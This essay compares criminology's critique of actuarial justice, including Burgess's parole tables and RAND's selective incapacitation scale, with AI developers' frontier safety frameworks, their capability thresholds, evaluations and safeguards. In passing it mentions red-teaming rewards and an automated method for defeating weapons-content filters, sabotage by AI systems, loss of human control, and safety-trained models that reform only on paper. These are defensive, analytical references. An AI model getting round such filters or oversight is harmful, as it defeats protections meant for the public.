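# What criminology's critique of actuarial risk management implies for AI safety frameworks

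## Background: risk assessment in criminal justice and in AI companies

Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how bad a harm would be in order to decide what to do before it happens. In criminal justice, it usually means predicting whether a defendant or prisoner will offend again. The Illinois parole board began using statistics for this in the early 1930s, and American courts now use scored questionnaires and algorithms. Companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted a similar practice. They test each new model for dangerous abilities and promise stronger precautions once a model reaches a level of ability they have set in advance.

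Criminologists have criticised risk assessment in punishment for decades. In the best-known criticism, *The New Penology*, Feeley and Simon (1992) argued that criminal justice was shifting its focus from individuals to managing dangerous groups. The implications of that criticism for AI companies are separate from the question of whether courts and police should use AI. Arrigo and Sellers (2023), in *The Politics of Actuarial Justice and Risk Assessment*, write about new technologies inside criminal justice systems. An article in Inquest likewise links the statistical tools of the 1930s to COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, two present-day instruments that estimate a person's likelihood of rearrest. In those cases software helps an official judge a defendant, whereas an AI company that tests its own model is judging a product.

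### The purposes of punishment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) describes legal punishment as a burden that the state imposes on purpose and that, unlike a tax or a parking ticket, also condemns what the offender did. On this account, a crime is a public wrong, so the offender has to answer for it to the whole political community, through its courts, as well as to the victim.

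People who defend punishment usually appeal to desert, deterrence, rehabilitation or incapacitation, which differ considerably in the role they give the offender's responsibility. On the desert view, the state should punish offenders in proportion to the wrong they chose to do, whether or not the punishment prevents anything. Responsibility is the entire basis of the sentence, since a person who did not commit the crime deserves no punishment for it. Some philosophers add that the sentence should communicate a message to the offender. Antony Duff, for instance, holds that the state should use it to try to persuade the offender to recognise the wrong and make amends.

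In deterrence, the state threatens a burden so that people who might offend decide against it, and it carries out the threat to keep it believable. Rehabilitation also aims to change future decisions, but it does so by working on the offender's character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* explains that deterrence gives an offender prudential reasons to obey, while rehabilitation tries to reshape the offender's moral motives. Both treat the offender as someone who makes choices. Rehabilitation can nonetheless weaken the idea of responsibility, because it invites officials to look for the causes of a crime and to see the offender partly as a patient. Harcourt's (2003) *From the Ne’er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* recounts that the lawyers and criminologists who met in Chicago in 1909 to promote individual treatment wanted to study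 each man's heredity, emotional temperament, childhood surroundings and present home.

Incapacitation means making it physically hard for someone to offend, usually by locking them up. It restricts choices without trying to influence them. Taken alone, it takes no account of what offenders deserve or might be persuaded to do. A sentence should last as long as the offender is dangerous, so officials need to predict future offending more than they need to establish guilt. Duff objects that purely preventive systems treat offenders as dangerous outsiders from whom the law-abiding need protection, when they are still members of the community who could recommit to its values. Another philosopher, Zachary Hoskins, has replied that deterrence treats everybody alike, as potential offenders. That seems a fair defence of deterrence, but it does little to justify incapacitation, which requires officials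 to identify particular people as dangerous.

Real systems mix these purposes. The federal sentencing statute requires a judge to consider just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public and the offender's need for training or treatment. The balance among them has shifted. By 1970 every American state had adopted indeterminate sentencing, in which the judge set a wide range and a parole board later decided when the prisoner was ready to leave. Research in the 1970s convinced many scholars and practitioners that punishment could not reform anyone (later findings have been somewhat more encouraging). Maine abolished parole in 1975, and over the next two decades nearly every state reduced the discretion of its judges and parole boards.

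### What an actuarial method is

An actuarial method makes predictions by combining recorded characteristics according to a fixed statistical rule, which is derived from the outcomes of many past cases. Suppose, for example, that a car insurer has one year's records for 100,000 drivers. Of the 10,000 drivers under 25, 1,000 made a claim, and of the 90,000 older drivers, 4,500 did. The insurer can expect claims from 10 percent of young drivers and 5 percent of the rest, and can set its prices to match. A new customer aged 22 pays the young driver's price from the first day, which doesn't imply that she has done anything wrong. She may be an extremely careful driver, but the insurer has no need to find out, because total claims across thousands of customers will be about what it predicted.

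The alternative is to rely on the judgement of experienced people, which the psychologist Paul Meehl called clinical prediction. Illinois used a poor version of it for parole. In the mid-1920s the state held more than 7,000 prisoners, and a supervisor of paroles with three assistants decided who could leave. They spent two or three minutes with each man they saw. Researchers who examined the system in 1927 and 1928 found the case files so disordered that sorting out one file could take a day or more.

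Ernest Burgess, a sociologist on that research team, proposed a statistical replacement. He studied the records of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and chose 21 characteristics associated with whether they had violated parole. These included the type of offence, the man's work record, his father's nationality and his "social type", such as "farm boy", "gangster" or "hobo". A man scored one point for each characteristic on which his subgroup had a below-average violation rate. Burgess then added up each man's points and calculated the violation rate at each level. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, compares the procedure to a life insurance statistician's tabulation of deaths by age, and reprints Burgess's results for 1,000 men. The last column below converts his percentages into numbers of men.

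| Points in the man's favour | Men | Violated parole | Number of violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% | 1 |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% | 3 |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% | 8 |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% | 16 |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% | 25 |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% | 30 |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% | 126 |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% | 57 |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% | 19 |

Of the 1,000 men, 285 violated parole. The base rate, which is the proportion of a population in which the predicted outcome occurs, was therefore 28.5 percent. This rate depends on which violations are counted. About two in five were minor, so a board that cared only about major violations would have used a base rate of roughly 17 percent.

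If a board had refused parole to everyone with six points or fewer, it would have kept 110 men in prison, of whom 76 went on to violate parole and 34 did not. Those 34 are false positives, harmless cases classed as dangerous. The board would also have released 209 men who went on to violate parole. These are false negatives, dangerous cases classed as harmless. A stricter board that refused everyone with nine points or fewer would have reduced false negatives to 83 but increased false positives to 195. The board cannot determine from the table which policy is better, because that depends on how much worse it is to release a man who breaks his parole than to hold one who would have kept it.

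Both kinds of error can be counted here only because every man in the sample was released on parole. Once a board acts on the scores, it can no longer count its false positives, because a man kept in prison has no chance to prove the prediction wrong. Men who are released and reoffend are still recorded as mistakes.

When an outcome is rare enough, even a test that sounds accurate can be wrong nearly every time it flags someone. Suppose 10 people in a population of 10,000 will do something terrible, and a test catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 509 people, only 9 of them correctly.

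Burgess held that his method would work for large numbers of men but would not be certain for any one of them. He also thought the parole board could release a man with a bad score under closer supervision instead of keeping him in prison. Illinois adopted his system almost at once, and in 1933 its legislature provided for hiring "sociologists and actuaries" to make predictions about every candidate for parole. By 1961, only one other state used statistical prediction in parole decisions. The practice became more widely accepted in the 1970s, with shorter lists of factors that relied heavily on the prisoner's criminal record.

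The early tables were only modestly more accurate than a blanket guess that every man will do what most men do. For Burgess's sample, the blanket guess is that nobody violates, which is wrong 285 times. Predicting that only men with six points or fewer will violate is wrong 243 times, an improvement of about 15 percent. Schuessler reports that two sociologists, Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan, compared 22 published tables with blanket guesses in this way and found an average improvement of 16 percent. The tables also went out of date. When another researcher checked the 1938 Illinois table against 1,108 men whom the state paroled in 1939 and 1940, violations had fallen at every score, so the table overstated the danger throughout. Ohlin's remedy was to correct the table each year with the latest results. An actuarial method therefore needs a steady supply of new outcomes as well as the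 original records.

### Safety frameworks at AI companies

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or the loss of human control over an AI system. The company tests a model for dangerous abilities and compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that should trigger stronger safeguards. Safeguards include filters on the model's output, limits on who may use it, and security against its theft. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. They noted that most of this activity was voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of it law. They also report that several companies released models in 2025 with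 extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, not on how probable a harm is. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a more direct alternative, a limit on the probability of a stated amount of damage, and consider it more principled.

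### The question

The criminological criticism raises two questions. Does managing danger by classification push aside the question of who is answerable for harm? And what does classification hide?

Public trials rest on answerability, the idea that a person who has done wrong must account for it to the community. A parole board that relies on risk scores can run smoothly for years without anyone raising this idea, because the scores only estimate what prisoners are likely to do. Similarly, an AI company might release a model with every safeguard its framework requires, and someone might still use the model to do great damage. The model's risk classification would not settle whether the company must answer for the damage, or to whom. However, a prisoner classified as high-risk is also the person who would answer for a new crime, whereas an AI framework classifies a model, and the company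 that built the model also wrote the risk categories.

The Illinois table is a small example of what classification hides. A parole officer reading a man's score would not see the decision to count minor violations, or the choice between 34 false positives and 195. In a related argument about AI legislation, Kaminski (2023) contends in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that treating AI's harms as risks is itself a choice, and that it brings predictable problems: lawmakers tend to neglect harms that are hard to quantify, and policy decisions can pass for technical ones. Kaminski also borrows the word "techno-correctionist" from Jessica Eaglin, a legal scholar who has studied risk tools in sentencing. It describes trying to fix a technology so that people can use it, while seldom asking whether they should use it at all. Kaminski's paper is the closest published parallel, but it concerns laws and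 government standards. Company frameworks raise the further problem that companies write the rules that are supposed to restrain them.

Other writers have come close to making this comparison. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing, in which a campaign against racist violence turned into a programme for modernising the police. Chen fears that critics of AI will likewise end up arguing only about audits and evaluations. The short opinion piece does not discuss risk scores. *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (2024) uses the sociologist Ulrich Beck's work on the "risk society" and treats risk management frameworks as a way of making the hazards of AI seem tolerable.

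Most work that applies criminology or theories of punishment directly to AI is about the AI systems themselves. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) proposes that criminologists study how groups of AI agents behave, and *Alignment Backfire* (2026) compares models that have gone through safety training to offenders who have completed a treatment programme on paper. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) draws on Michel Foucault's history of the prison and on scholarship about mass imprisonment to examine control by algorithm. None of them examines whether the new penology describes how AI developers govern themselves, and there appears to be no published work that does. Research on actuarial justice and research on AI safety frameworks have developed separately, with different authors and evidence. A comparison between them is therefore an inference from both, and a finding about parole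 boards is evidence about AI companies only where the two work in the same way.

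## What Feeley and Simon said about actuarial justice, and how it was tested

Malcolm Feeley, a political scientist at Berkeley's law school, and Jonathan Simon, who had recently studied there, wrote *The New Penology* for a small California conference on how to keep prison numbers down. The American prison population had grown extraordinarily fast during a decade when reported crime rose only modestly and the victimization rate fell. Feeley and Simon connected this growth with a change in how officials thought about punishment. They argued that the change showed in how officials talked, what they were trying to achieve and the methods they used.

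Zysman and Sicardi (2019), in *¿Una justicia actuarial?*, interviewed Feeley and Simon about the article decades later. Feeley remembered that the prison officials in the audience were baffled. Simon had appealed to them as people who wanted to change lives, not rearrange luggage in an airport. In 1994 Feeley and Simon published a chapter called "Actuarial Justice", and they have used that phrase and "the new penology" interchangeably ever since. Simon prefers "actuarial justice" because it refers to how officials claim to know whom to control.

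### Three shifts

The shift in language is from guilt and diagnosis to probability. Under the older approach, a judge asks how blameworthy a man with three burglary convictions is, and a prison psychologist asks what drives him to steal. An official who thinks actuarially asks how often men with his record are arrested again. Slingeneyer (2007), in *The new penology*, explains that officials then treat crime the way a social insurance scheme treats illness or unemployment, as a normal risk that will always occur at some rate. They try to predict it and limit the damage, without needing a theory of its causes. The phrase "career criminal", for example, identifies people who offend often without explaining why they do.

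Feeley had met the idea in accident law. In *Reflexiones sobre los orígenes de la justicia actuarial*, he recalls spending his early mornings in 1972 in Guido Calabresi's course at Yale and the rest of the day in New Haven's misdemeanour courts. Calabresi argued that finding out who was at fault in an accident cost more than the accident itself, and that a sensible system would leave fault aside and manage accidents efficiently. Insurers already worked this way. Feeley began to see petty crime as something like a dented bumper. A typical fine was $50 or $100, whereas an accident could add two or three times that amount to a driver's insurance premium every year for three to five years.

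Objectives shift from correcting offenders to running the system well, which Slingeneyer illustrates with drug tests. An agency that wants to treat addiction has to find out whether the people in its care can now manage their drug use, which is slow and expensive. A urine test shows only whether one sample was positive. If a parole office carries out 1,000 tests in a year and 900 come back negative, it can report the number of tests and the pass rate without knowing whether anyone has recovered.

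A parolee's return to prison is a failure if parole is meant to settle people back into ordinary life, but if parole is meant to keep risky people under watch, the same return is evidence that the parole officer was paying attention. Slingeneyer notes that officials accordingly began to speak of a "rate of return" instead of recidivism, and that a high rate could count as successful control. Unlike the old measure, the new one protects the agency, which can credit supervision with keeping parolees in line when few return and with catching them when many do. It is therefore hard to name a result that would show the agency is failing.

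It seems fairer to judge parole staff by what their office controls than by outcomes that also depend on rents, wages and the supply of heroin. But a manager who counts only what the office controls is no longer checking whether the office does any good.

Penal techniques shifted from treating individuals to sorting groups. Prisons had always classified inmates, but they used to do it to match each one to a suitable treatment. Under the new penology, officials classify offenders to ration cells and staff. High-risk offenders go to prison, where they cannot offend against the public for a while, and the rest are supervised in proportion to their risk. Simon found parole files sorted into "control", "service" and "minimum supervision", labels that determined the officer's work in advance. He and Feeley linked this sorting to the idea of an underclass, a group that the rest of society regards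 as permanently poor and collectively dangerous. An official who sees parolees this way has little reason to spend money on helping them fit in.

### Selective incapacitation

Feeley and Simon based much of their confidence on a proposal called selective incapacitation. *The Incapacitative Effect of Imprisonment*, an early paper on the subject, defines it as confining people because they, unlike others, are predicted to offend if free.

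The best-known study, *Selective Incapacitation* (Greenwood and Abrahamse, 1982), came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. It used a survey of about 2,100 men in the prisons and jails of California, Michigan and Texas, who reported how many crimes they had committed before their latest arrest. Their answers were extremely uneven. Half of those who had committed robbery reported fewer than five robberies a year, while a tenth reported more than 87. Among burglars, half reported fewer than six burglaries a year and a tenth more than 230.

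The study's case for selective sentencing starts from a simple model. Let λ be the number of crimes an offender commits in a year of freedom, q the chance that any one crime leads to arrest and conviction, J the chance that a conviction leads to prison, and S the average time served in years. The fraction of his crimes that he still commits, compared with never going to prison at all, is

1 / (1 + λqJS).

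If a robber commits ten crimes a year (λ), has a 3 percent chance of being convicted for each (q) and a 50 percent chance of prison if convicted (J), and serves two years (S), then λqJS is 0.3 and prison prevents 23 percent of his crimes. The model assumes that prison neither deters anyone nor makes anyone worse, and that no new robber replaces an imprisoned one.

Now suppose there are 100 robbers, of whom 90 commit 5 robberies a year and 10 commit 87, with the same chances of conviction and prison. The table applies the formula to three policies. The two robbery rates and the chances of conviction and prison come from the RAND report, and the other numbers are invented.

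| Policy | Robberies a year | Men in prison at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone serves two years | 632 | 19 |
| High-rate men serve four years and low-rate men one, with no mistakes | 558 | 15 |
| The same terms, but the court misses five high-rate men and wrongly picks five low-rate men | 673 | 14 |

If the court identifies high-rate offenders perfectly, both crime and the prison population fall, which is why the idea appealed to people who wanted fewer prisoners. If it finds only half of the high-rate men, there are more robberies than under equal sentences, because the five it missed serve one year instead of two. The case for the policy therefore depends on how accurately anyone can identify high-rate offenders.

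Greenwood's tool for this was a scale of seven yes-or-no facts. A man scored one point for each that applied to him: he had spent more than half of the previous two years locked up, had an earlier conviction for the same type of crime, had a conviction before the age of 16, had been in a state or federal juvenile institution, had used heroin or barbiturates in the previous two years, had used them as a juvenile, and had worked less than half of the previous two years. None of the seven describes the robbery for which the judge is sentencing him. Greenwood estimated that sentencing with the scale could reduce robbery in California by 20 percent without adding to the prison population, and legislators in some states introduced bills to put the idea into practice.

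Visher's *The Rand Inmate Survey*, published by the National Academy of Sciences, reexamined the original answers and RAND's computer code. In the California and Michigan prisons, only 49 percent of the men first chosen for the survey had taken part, although the researchers found matched replacements. Only 56 percent of respondents gave answers that agreed acceptably with their official files, partly because the files were incomplete, especially on juvenile crime. Courts would have the same problem, since they would have to score defendants from those files. The sample also consisted of men already in custody, whereas a judge has to choose among everyone convicted. Nobody had tested the scale on a new group of offenders, so its accuracy outside the sample was unknown.

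Her recalculation produced a smaller reduction in robbery than Greenwood's 20 percent. A later analysis followed more than 2,400 men from California's prisons of the early 1960s, and it did not support selective incapacitation either, for both technical and ethical reasons. The finding that a small share of offenders commit most of the crime is more robust than the estimated crime reduction. Researchers can know that a tenth of robbers commit most of the robberies without being able to identify those robbers.

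In the interview, Simon said one of his and Feeley's biggest mistakes was reading RAND's proposal as a clear sign of where punishment was heading. California's legislature instead adopted a "three strikes" law in 1994, with very long sentences for repeat offenders. Simon called the law completely non-actuarial because it let prosecutors decide who was dangerous without any evidence.

### Objections

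Some critics replied that the new penology was not new. Burgess had sorted Illinois prisoners by score in the 1920s. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace the tools to the eugenic belief that an inferior subclass, tainted from birth, committed most crime. If they are right, the link between risk scores and a dangerous underclass is also much older than the 1970s. This objection defeats any claim that the technique itself was new, but it is weaker against a claim that its use spread, since for decades hardly any other state followed Illinois.

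A more damaging objection is that Feeley and Simon described what managers wrote and assumed that staff did it. The sociologist Mona Lynch tested this assumption by observing parole agents in a California field office, and published the results in 1998. Managers had largely adopted the language of risk and wanted agents to supervise parolees according to their classification. The agents resisted. They saw themselves as crime fighters, trusted their own instincts about particular parolees and resented the paperwork. Lynch's findings come from one office, so they don't establish how common such resistance was. But they show that an agency's official method is poor evidence of what its employees do, and that an agency can change its language well before it changes its techniques.

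Leonidas Cheliotis, a criminologist, generalised the point in 2006. He criticised the picture of prison and probation staff as robotic bureaucrats in what the sociologist Max Weber had called an "iron cage" of rules. He argued that criminal justice organisations are unpredictable and that a theory that ignores this is incomplete. He also found the historical and empirical basis of the new penology thin, and concluded that the theory could serve as a hypothesis or perhaps as a warning about what punishment might become. His conclusion seems about right for the 1992 article, which describes a pattern and gives some striking examples but does not measure how far the pattern extends.

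Rehabilitation also survived, sometimes as part of the new methods. Slingeneyer describes assessments that score both an offender's risk and his needs, in areas such as employment, drug use and social contacts, so that a programme can address those needs. The new penology influences which needs count, since staff work on those statistically linked to reoffending, whatever the offender thinks he needs. But an agency that tries to find a man a job because jobs reduce crime is still trying to change his life. Feeley accepts that many probation officers kept the outlook of the welfare state. He calls criminal justice staff bilingual, meaning that they switch between talking about individuals and talking about risk groups without noticing.

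Public anger was the hardest thing to reconcile with the thesis. During the 1990s, politicians won elections by promising severity, which they defended mostly by saying that criminals deserved it. About seventeen states adopted programmes that could hold violent sex offenders indefinitely. Simon attributes these programmes more to the popular image of a monster than to any scientific estimate of risk. In *The form and limits of the new penology*, Simon and Feeley (2003) conceded much of this. They wrote that the new penology had not yet produced a believable public account of crime or become the language of politicians and the media. The public still talked about crime as wickedness, while experts discussed how well the system ran.

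Feeley and Simon disagree about what the anger meant. Feeley sees the victims' rights movement as a return to primitive vengeance that pushed the technocrats aside for about twenty years. Simon suspects that the talk of deserved punishment hid a commitment to locking up large numbers of people simply to keep them off the streets, which would itself be a way of governing by risk. Feeley's reading fits the timing better, because algorithms returned to favour as the movement's influence faded. Simon's is difficult to test because it treats legislators' stated aims as a disguise. Simon also describes a practice that the original thesis does not easily explain. California scores every prisoner for the risk of reoffending, yet the officials who decide whether to release prisoners serving life sentences give more weight to signs of remorse and an understanding of why they committed the crime.

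### Feeley's answer

Feeley replied to his critics by separating a strong version of actuarial justice from a weak one. In the strong version, agencies make valid and reliable predictions and act on them, which he agreed had rarely happened. In the weak version, even if the predictions are poor, the ambition to predict is enough to create new organisations with goals and powers that courts would not otherwise have allowed.

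His evidence is the history of bail reform. In the early 1960s Herbert Sturz, a young social worker and magazine writer in New York, learned that people arrested for minor offences were sitting in jail because they could not raise $500 for bail, or even the 10% fee that a bail bondsman charged. He founded the Vera Institute, whose volunteers interviewed new arrestees about their homes, jobs and telephone bills. The volunteers recommended releasing people with strong community ties without payment, expecting them to return for trial. Caleb Foote, a law professor, wanted the courts to enforce a constitutional right to bail instead. Liberal reformers preferred Sturz's approach, and Foote's proposal was never properly considered.

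The new agencies claimed they could predict who would appear in court. Politics then turned towards law and order. In 1984 Congress authorised preventive detention throughout the federal courts, allowing people to be held before trial because they might be dangerous, and the agencies began to predict danger as well as flight. Feeley had warned of this in print the year before. The agencies later also ran drug tests on people who had not been convicted and monitored them electronically. By 2003, pretrial programmes operated in 337 jurisdictions, but few had a validated way of assessing risk.

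Feeley also noticed that in New York, more elaborate prediction models needed more information about each defendant, so more files had gaps. The agency made no recommendation in those cases, and judges read that as advice against release. By his account, improving the model therefore kept more people in jail.

This history is persuasive about how easily a tool's purpose can change. It is limited as proof because Feeley was a participant who had opposed the reform, and because he describes a powerful conservative movement that wanted preventive detention anyway. The prediction agencies made detention easier to adopt, but Congress might well have authorised it without them. The weak version also risks being too broad, since almost any organisation that talks about risk could count as an example. It keeps some content if one asks what the organisation is now permitted to do that it could not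 do before. Pretrial agencies, for example, now supervise people whom the law presumes innocent.

### From a description to a criticism

None of this yet shows that actuarial justice is wrong. As Slingeneyer points out, Feeley and Simon offered the new penology as a grid for analysing changes in punishment, not as a doctrine about how the state ought to punish. They also did not attribute these changes to a deliberate plan. People who accept their description can disagree completely about whether actuarial justice is good. Simon mentions Vincent Chiao, a legal theorist who thinks that criminal law *should* work like administrative law and aim at the general welfare, with no special concern for giving individuals what they deserve. Feeley defends drink-driving limits and helmet laws on actuarial grounds but hesitates to extend that reasoning to criminal law. German judges he spoke to disliked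 even the drink-driving limits, because many people drink and drive without having an accident.

So a critic has to add a moral premise, and which premise is needed depends on the part of the thesis being applied. Four parts matter here, and a practice can fit some without fitting the others. For example, the RAND proposal treated people as members of groups, but it aimed to reduce robbery, a goal outside the prison system. Drug testing can lead an agency to focus on its own operations, even when the tests aren't used to predict anything.

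One claim is that probability replaces fault. In criminal justice this is only partly true, since courts still have to convict before they sentence, though pretrial detention comes close. It becomes an objection if the state owes each person it burdens a judgement about what that person did. With an AI model there is no offender to judge, and the premise would have to concern the people who built or used it. (Feeley and Simon also noticed that agencies were passing some of the duty to manage crime on to individuals and communities, which later writers call responsibilization.)

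Another claim is that the system comes to be judged by its own procedures. A critic who makes this claim needs to say what the system is for and show that someone could find out whether it achieves that purpose. Otherwise, a count of completed tests may be the best measure available.

Officials who treat people as members of groups are doing what every insurer does, and few people object when a 22-year-old pays more for car insurance. The objection depends on the stakes, and is much stronger when the result is two more years in prison. It also assumes that whoever is treated this way is a person entitled to individual consideration.

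The last claim is that moral choices are presented as technical ones. The RAND report says its purpose is to provide objective evidence, not to take sides. Yet its researchers chose to concentrate on robbery and burglary, tested whether they could drop the more controversial items from the scale, and kept one that adds a point for unemployment. Like the Illinois parole board, anyone who used the scale would have to decide how many low-rate robbers may serve extra years so that the court catches one more high-rate robber. The claim depends on the premise that such decisions belong to people who must answer for them in public.

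## How capability-threshold frameworks work

An AI company takes longer to classify a model than a clerk would take to apply the RAND scale, which only requires adding up seven yes-or-no answers. The company's staff choose a threat, describe the ability that would make it real, test the model for that ability and judge whether the model has it. If it does, they add safeguards and assess the remaining risk, and executives decide whether to go ahead.

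Three leading developers follow rules of this kind that they wrote themselves. The current versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to meet new legal requirements but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
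|---|---|---|---|
| Version in force | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2025 |
| Dangers with thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and loss of human control | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI |
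| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Where the company reports results | Risk Reports and system cards | Safety reports and model cards | System cards |

### Choosing threats and writing thresholds

Google first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could contribute to severe harm. It then defines a "critical capability level" as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to contribute to harm in one of those ways. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, the "tracked capability level", for harm that would be significant but not severe.

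This stage produces the framework itself, and the three companies differ in which threats they cover. Google and OpenAI both track cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for them, although the company tests its models' hacking skills and restricts their use. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in 2025, while Google still has a level for "harmful manipulation", which it labels exploratory.

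A capability threshold is a one- or two-sentence description of what an AI system can do. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use them "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

The phrase about technical backgrounds is fairly easy to apply, because Anthropic gives the example of an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, but "significantly" is much harder. Suppose 1,000 people with such degrees tried to build a weapon, and one would succeed using textbooks and search engines but three would succeed using the model. The model has tripled the number of weapons, yet 997 of the 1,000 still fail. Whether that is significant help depends on whether one counts weapons or the share of people who succeed. OpenAI's equivalent threshold,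 "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, has the same ambiguity. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the phrase could refer to enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them.

"Help" also needs a point of comparison. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives no baseline for CB-1 and relies on the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk".

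Anthropic has tried to define its threshold for automated research more exactly. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If developers normally triple both computing power and efficiency each year, the combined gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two, so an 81-fold gain in a single year would count as double speed.

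The numbers narrow the question, but someone still has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's contribution, and nobody can get that estimate by testing the model. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants the threshold to catch runaway acceleration. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

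### Testing the model and judging the result

Company staff then test the model, sometimes with outside specialists. Google calls its tests "early warning evaluations" and runs them before a new model's first release outside the company, except for some small, low-risk releases to trusted testers. It repeats the tests on a later version if that version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the case for releasing it. Evaluators give the model extra software and computing power, since a determined attacker would do the same.

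A test can only set a lower bound on what a model can do, but the company needs to know the most that anyone could get it to do. Google leaves a margin for this by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, so that a model is unlikely to pass a critical level between one full assessment and the next. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff examine how close it is to the critical level. If they decide it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. That could sensibly correct a badly placed threshold, but it also lets the people who respond to alerts control what triggers them. Anthropic's original policy set a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer in scale, which the company dropped in 2024 because the science of testing could not support so precise a figure.

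No formula converts the test results into a classification, unlike in Burgess's system, where a man with six points belonged in the six-point group whatever the parole board thought of him. Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance, but since October 2024 it has relied on an argument that draws on all the available evidence, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or exaggerate old ones. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders can't work out the classification from the scores. For example, *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, compares results from a test of whether models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and an unreleased model known as Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, but neither score is enough to determine whether a model could replace the whole research staff.

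Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold at the time, but added that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company assessed Astra, a model it had not yet released. After a few days of tests and advice from experts, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the higher of its two levels, and announced this the next day. The decision was cautious, because the company did not wait for proof that Astra had the ability. But OpenAI's 2025 framework had specified safeguards only for the lower level, "High".

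Outside reviewers can agree with a developer about how dangerous a model is and still disagree about how to classify it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice reviewed Anthropic's conclusions about automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, in the February 2026 report, that the risk was very low. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. This time METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

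### Safeguards

Anthropic lists its safeguards in a table with one column for what the company plans to do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. A model that crosses CB-1 receives AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers, which are separate AI programs that screen conversations for dangerous content and block it. Vetted users can get exemptions, and outsiders can earn rewards for finding ways around the classifiers. Other controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.

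At CB-2, the higher threshold for weapons, Anthropic's recommendations for developers differ considerably from its own commitments. This threshold covers models that could stand in for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds and whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models be able to withstand even well-resourced attackers. It thinks this would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, which also produced the scale for robbers. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat early. Until February 2026, it had committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did.

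Google also uses RAND's security levels. It recommends an enhanced version of level 2 for models that reach its critical capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress, and level 4 for one that could replace any of its AI research teams at a similar cost. Google describes a process for developing and testing filters and similar measures, but it may choose the details only once a model reaches the relevant capability level. It argues that it can't always know in advance what will work on models more capable than today's.

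OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this standard would be right at any level of capability, so it tells a reader very little. The criticism is fair, because a company can fail such a standard only if someone has said how much evidence would be sufficient.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals for improving its safeguards. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal from February 2026 was to develop, by January 2027, an in-house method of defeating its weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its reward programme. The company had "moderate confidence" of success. It built an automated system, compared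 the results with those of outsiders who had attacked its biological weapons filters between April and September, and marked the goal complete on 6 October. Unlike most of the thresholds, this goal was specific enough that the company could clearly have missed it, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.
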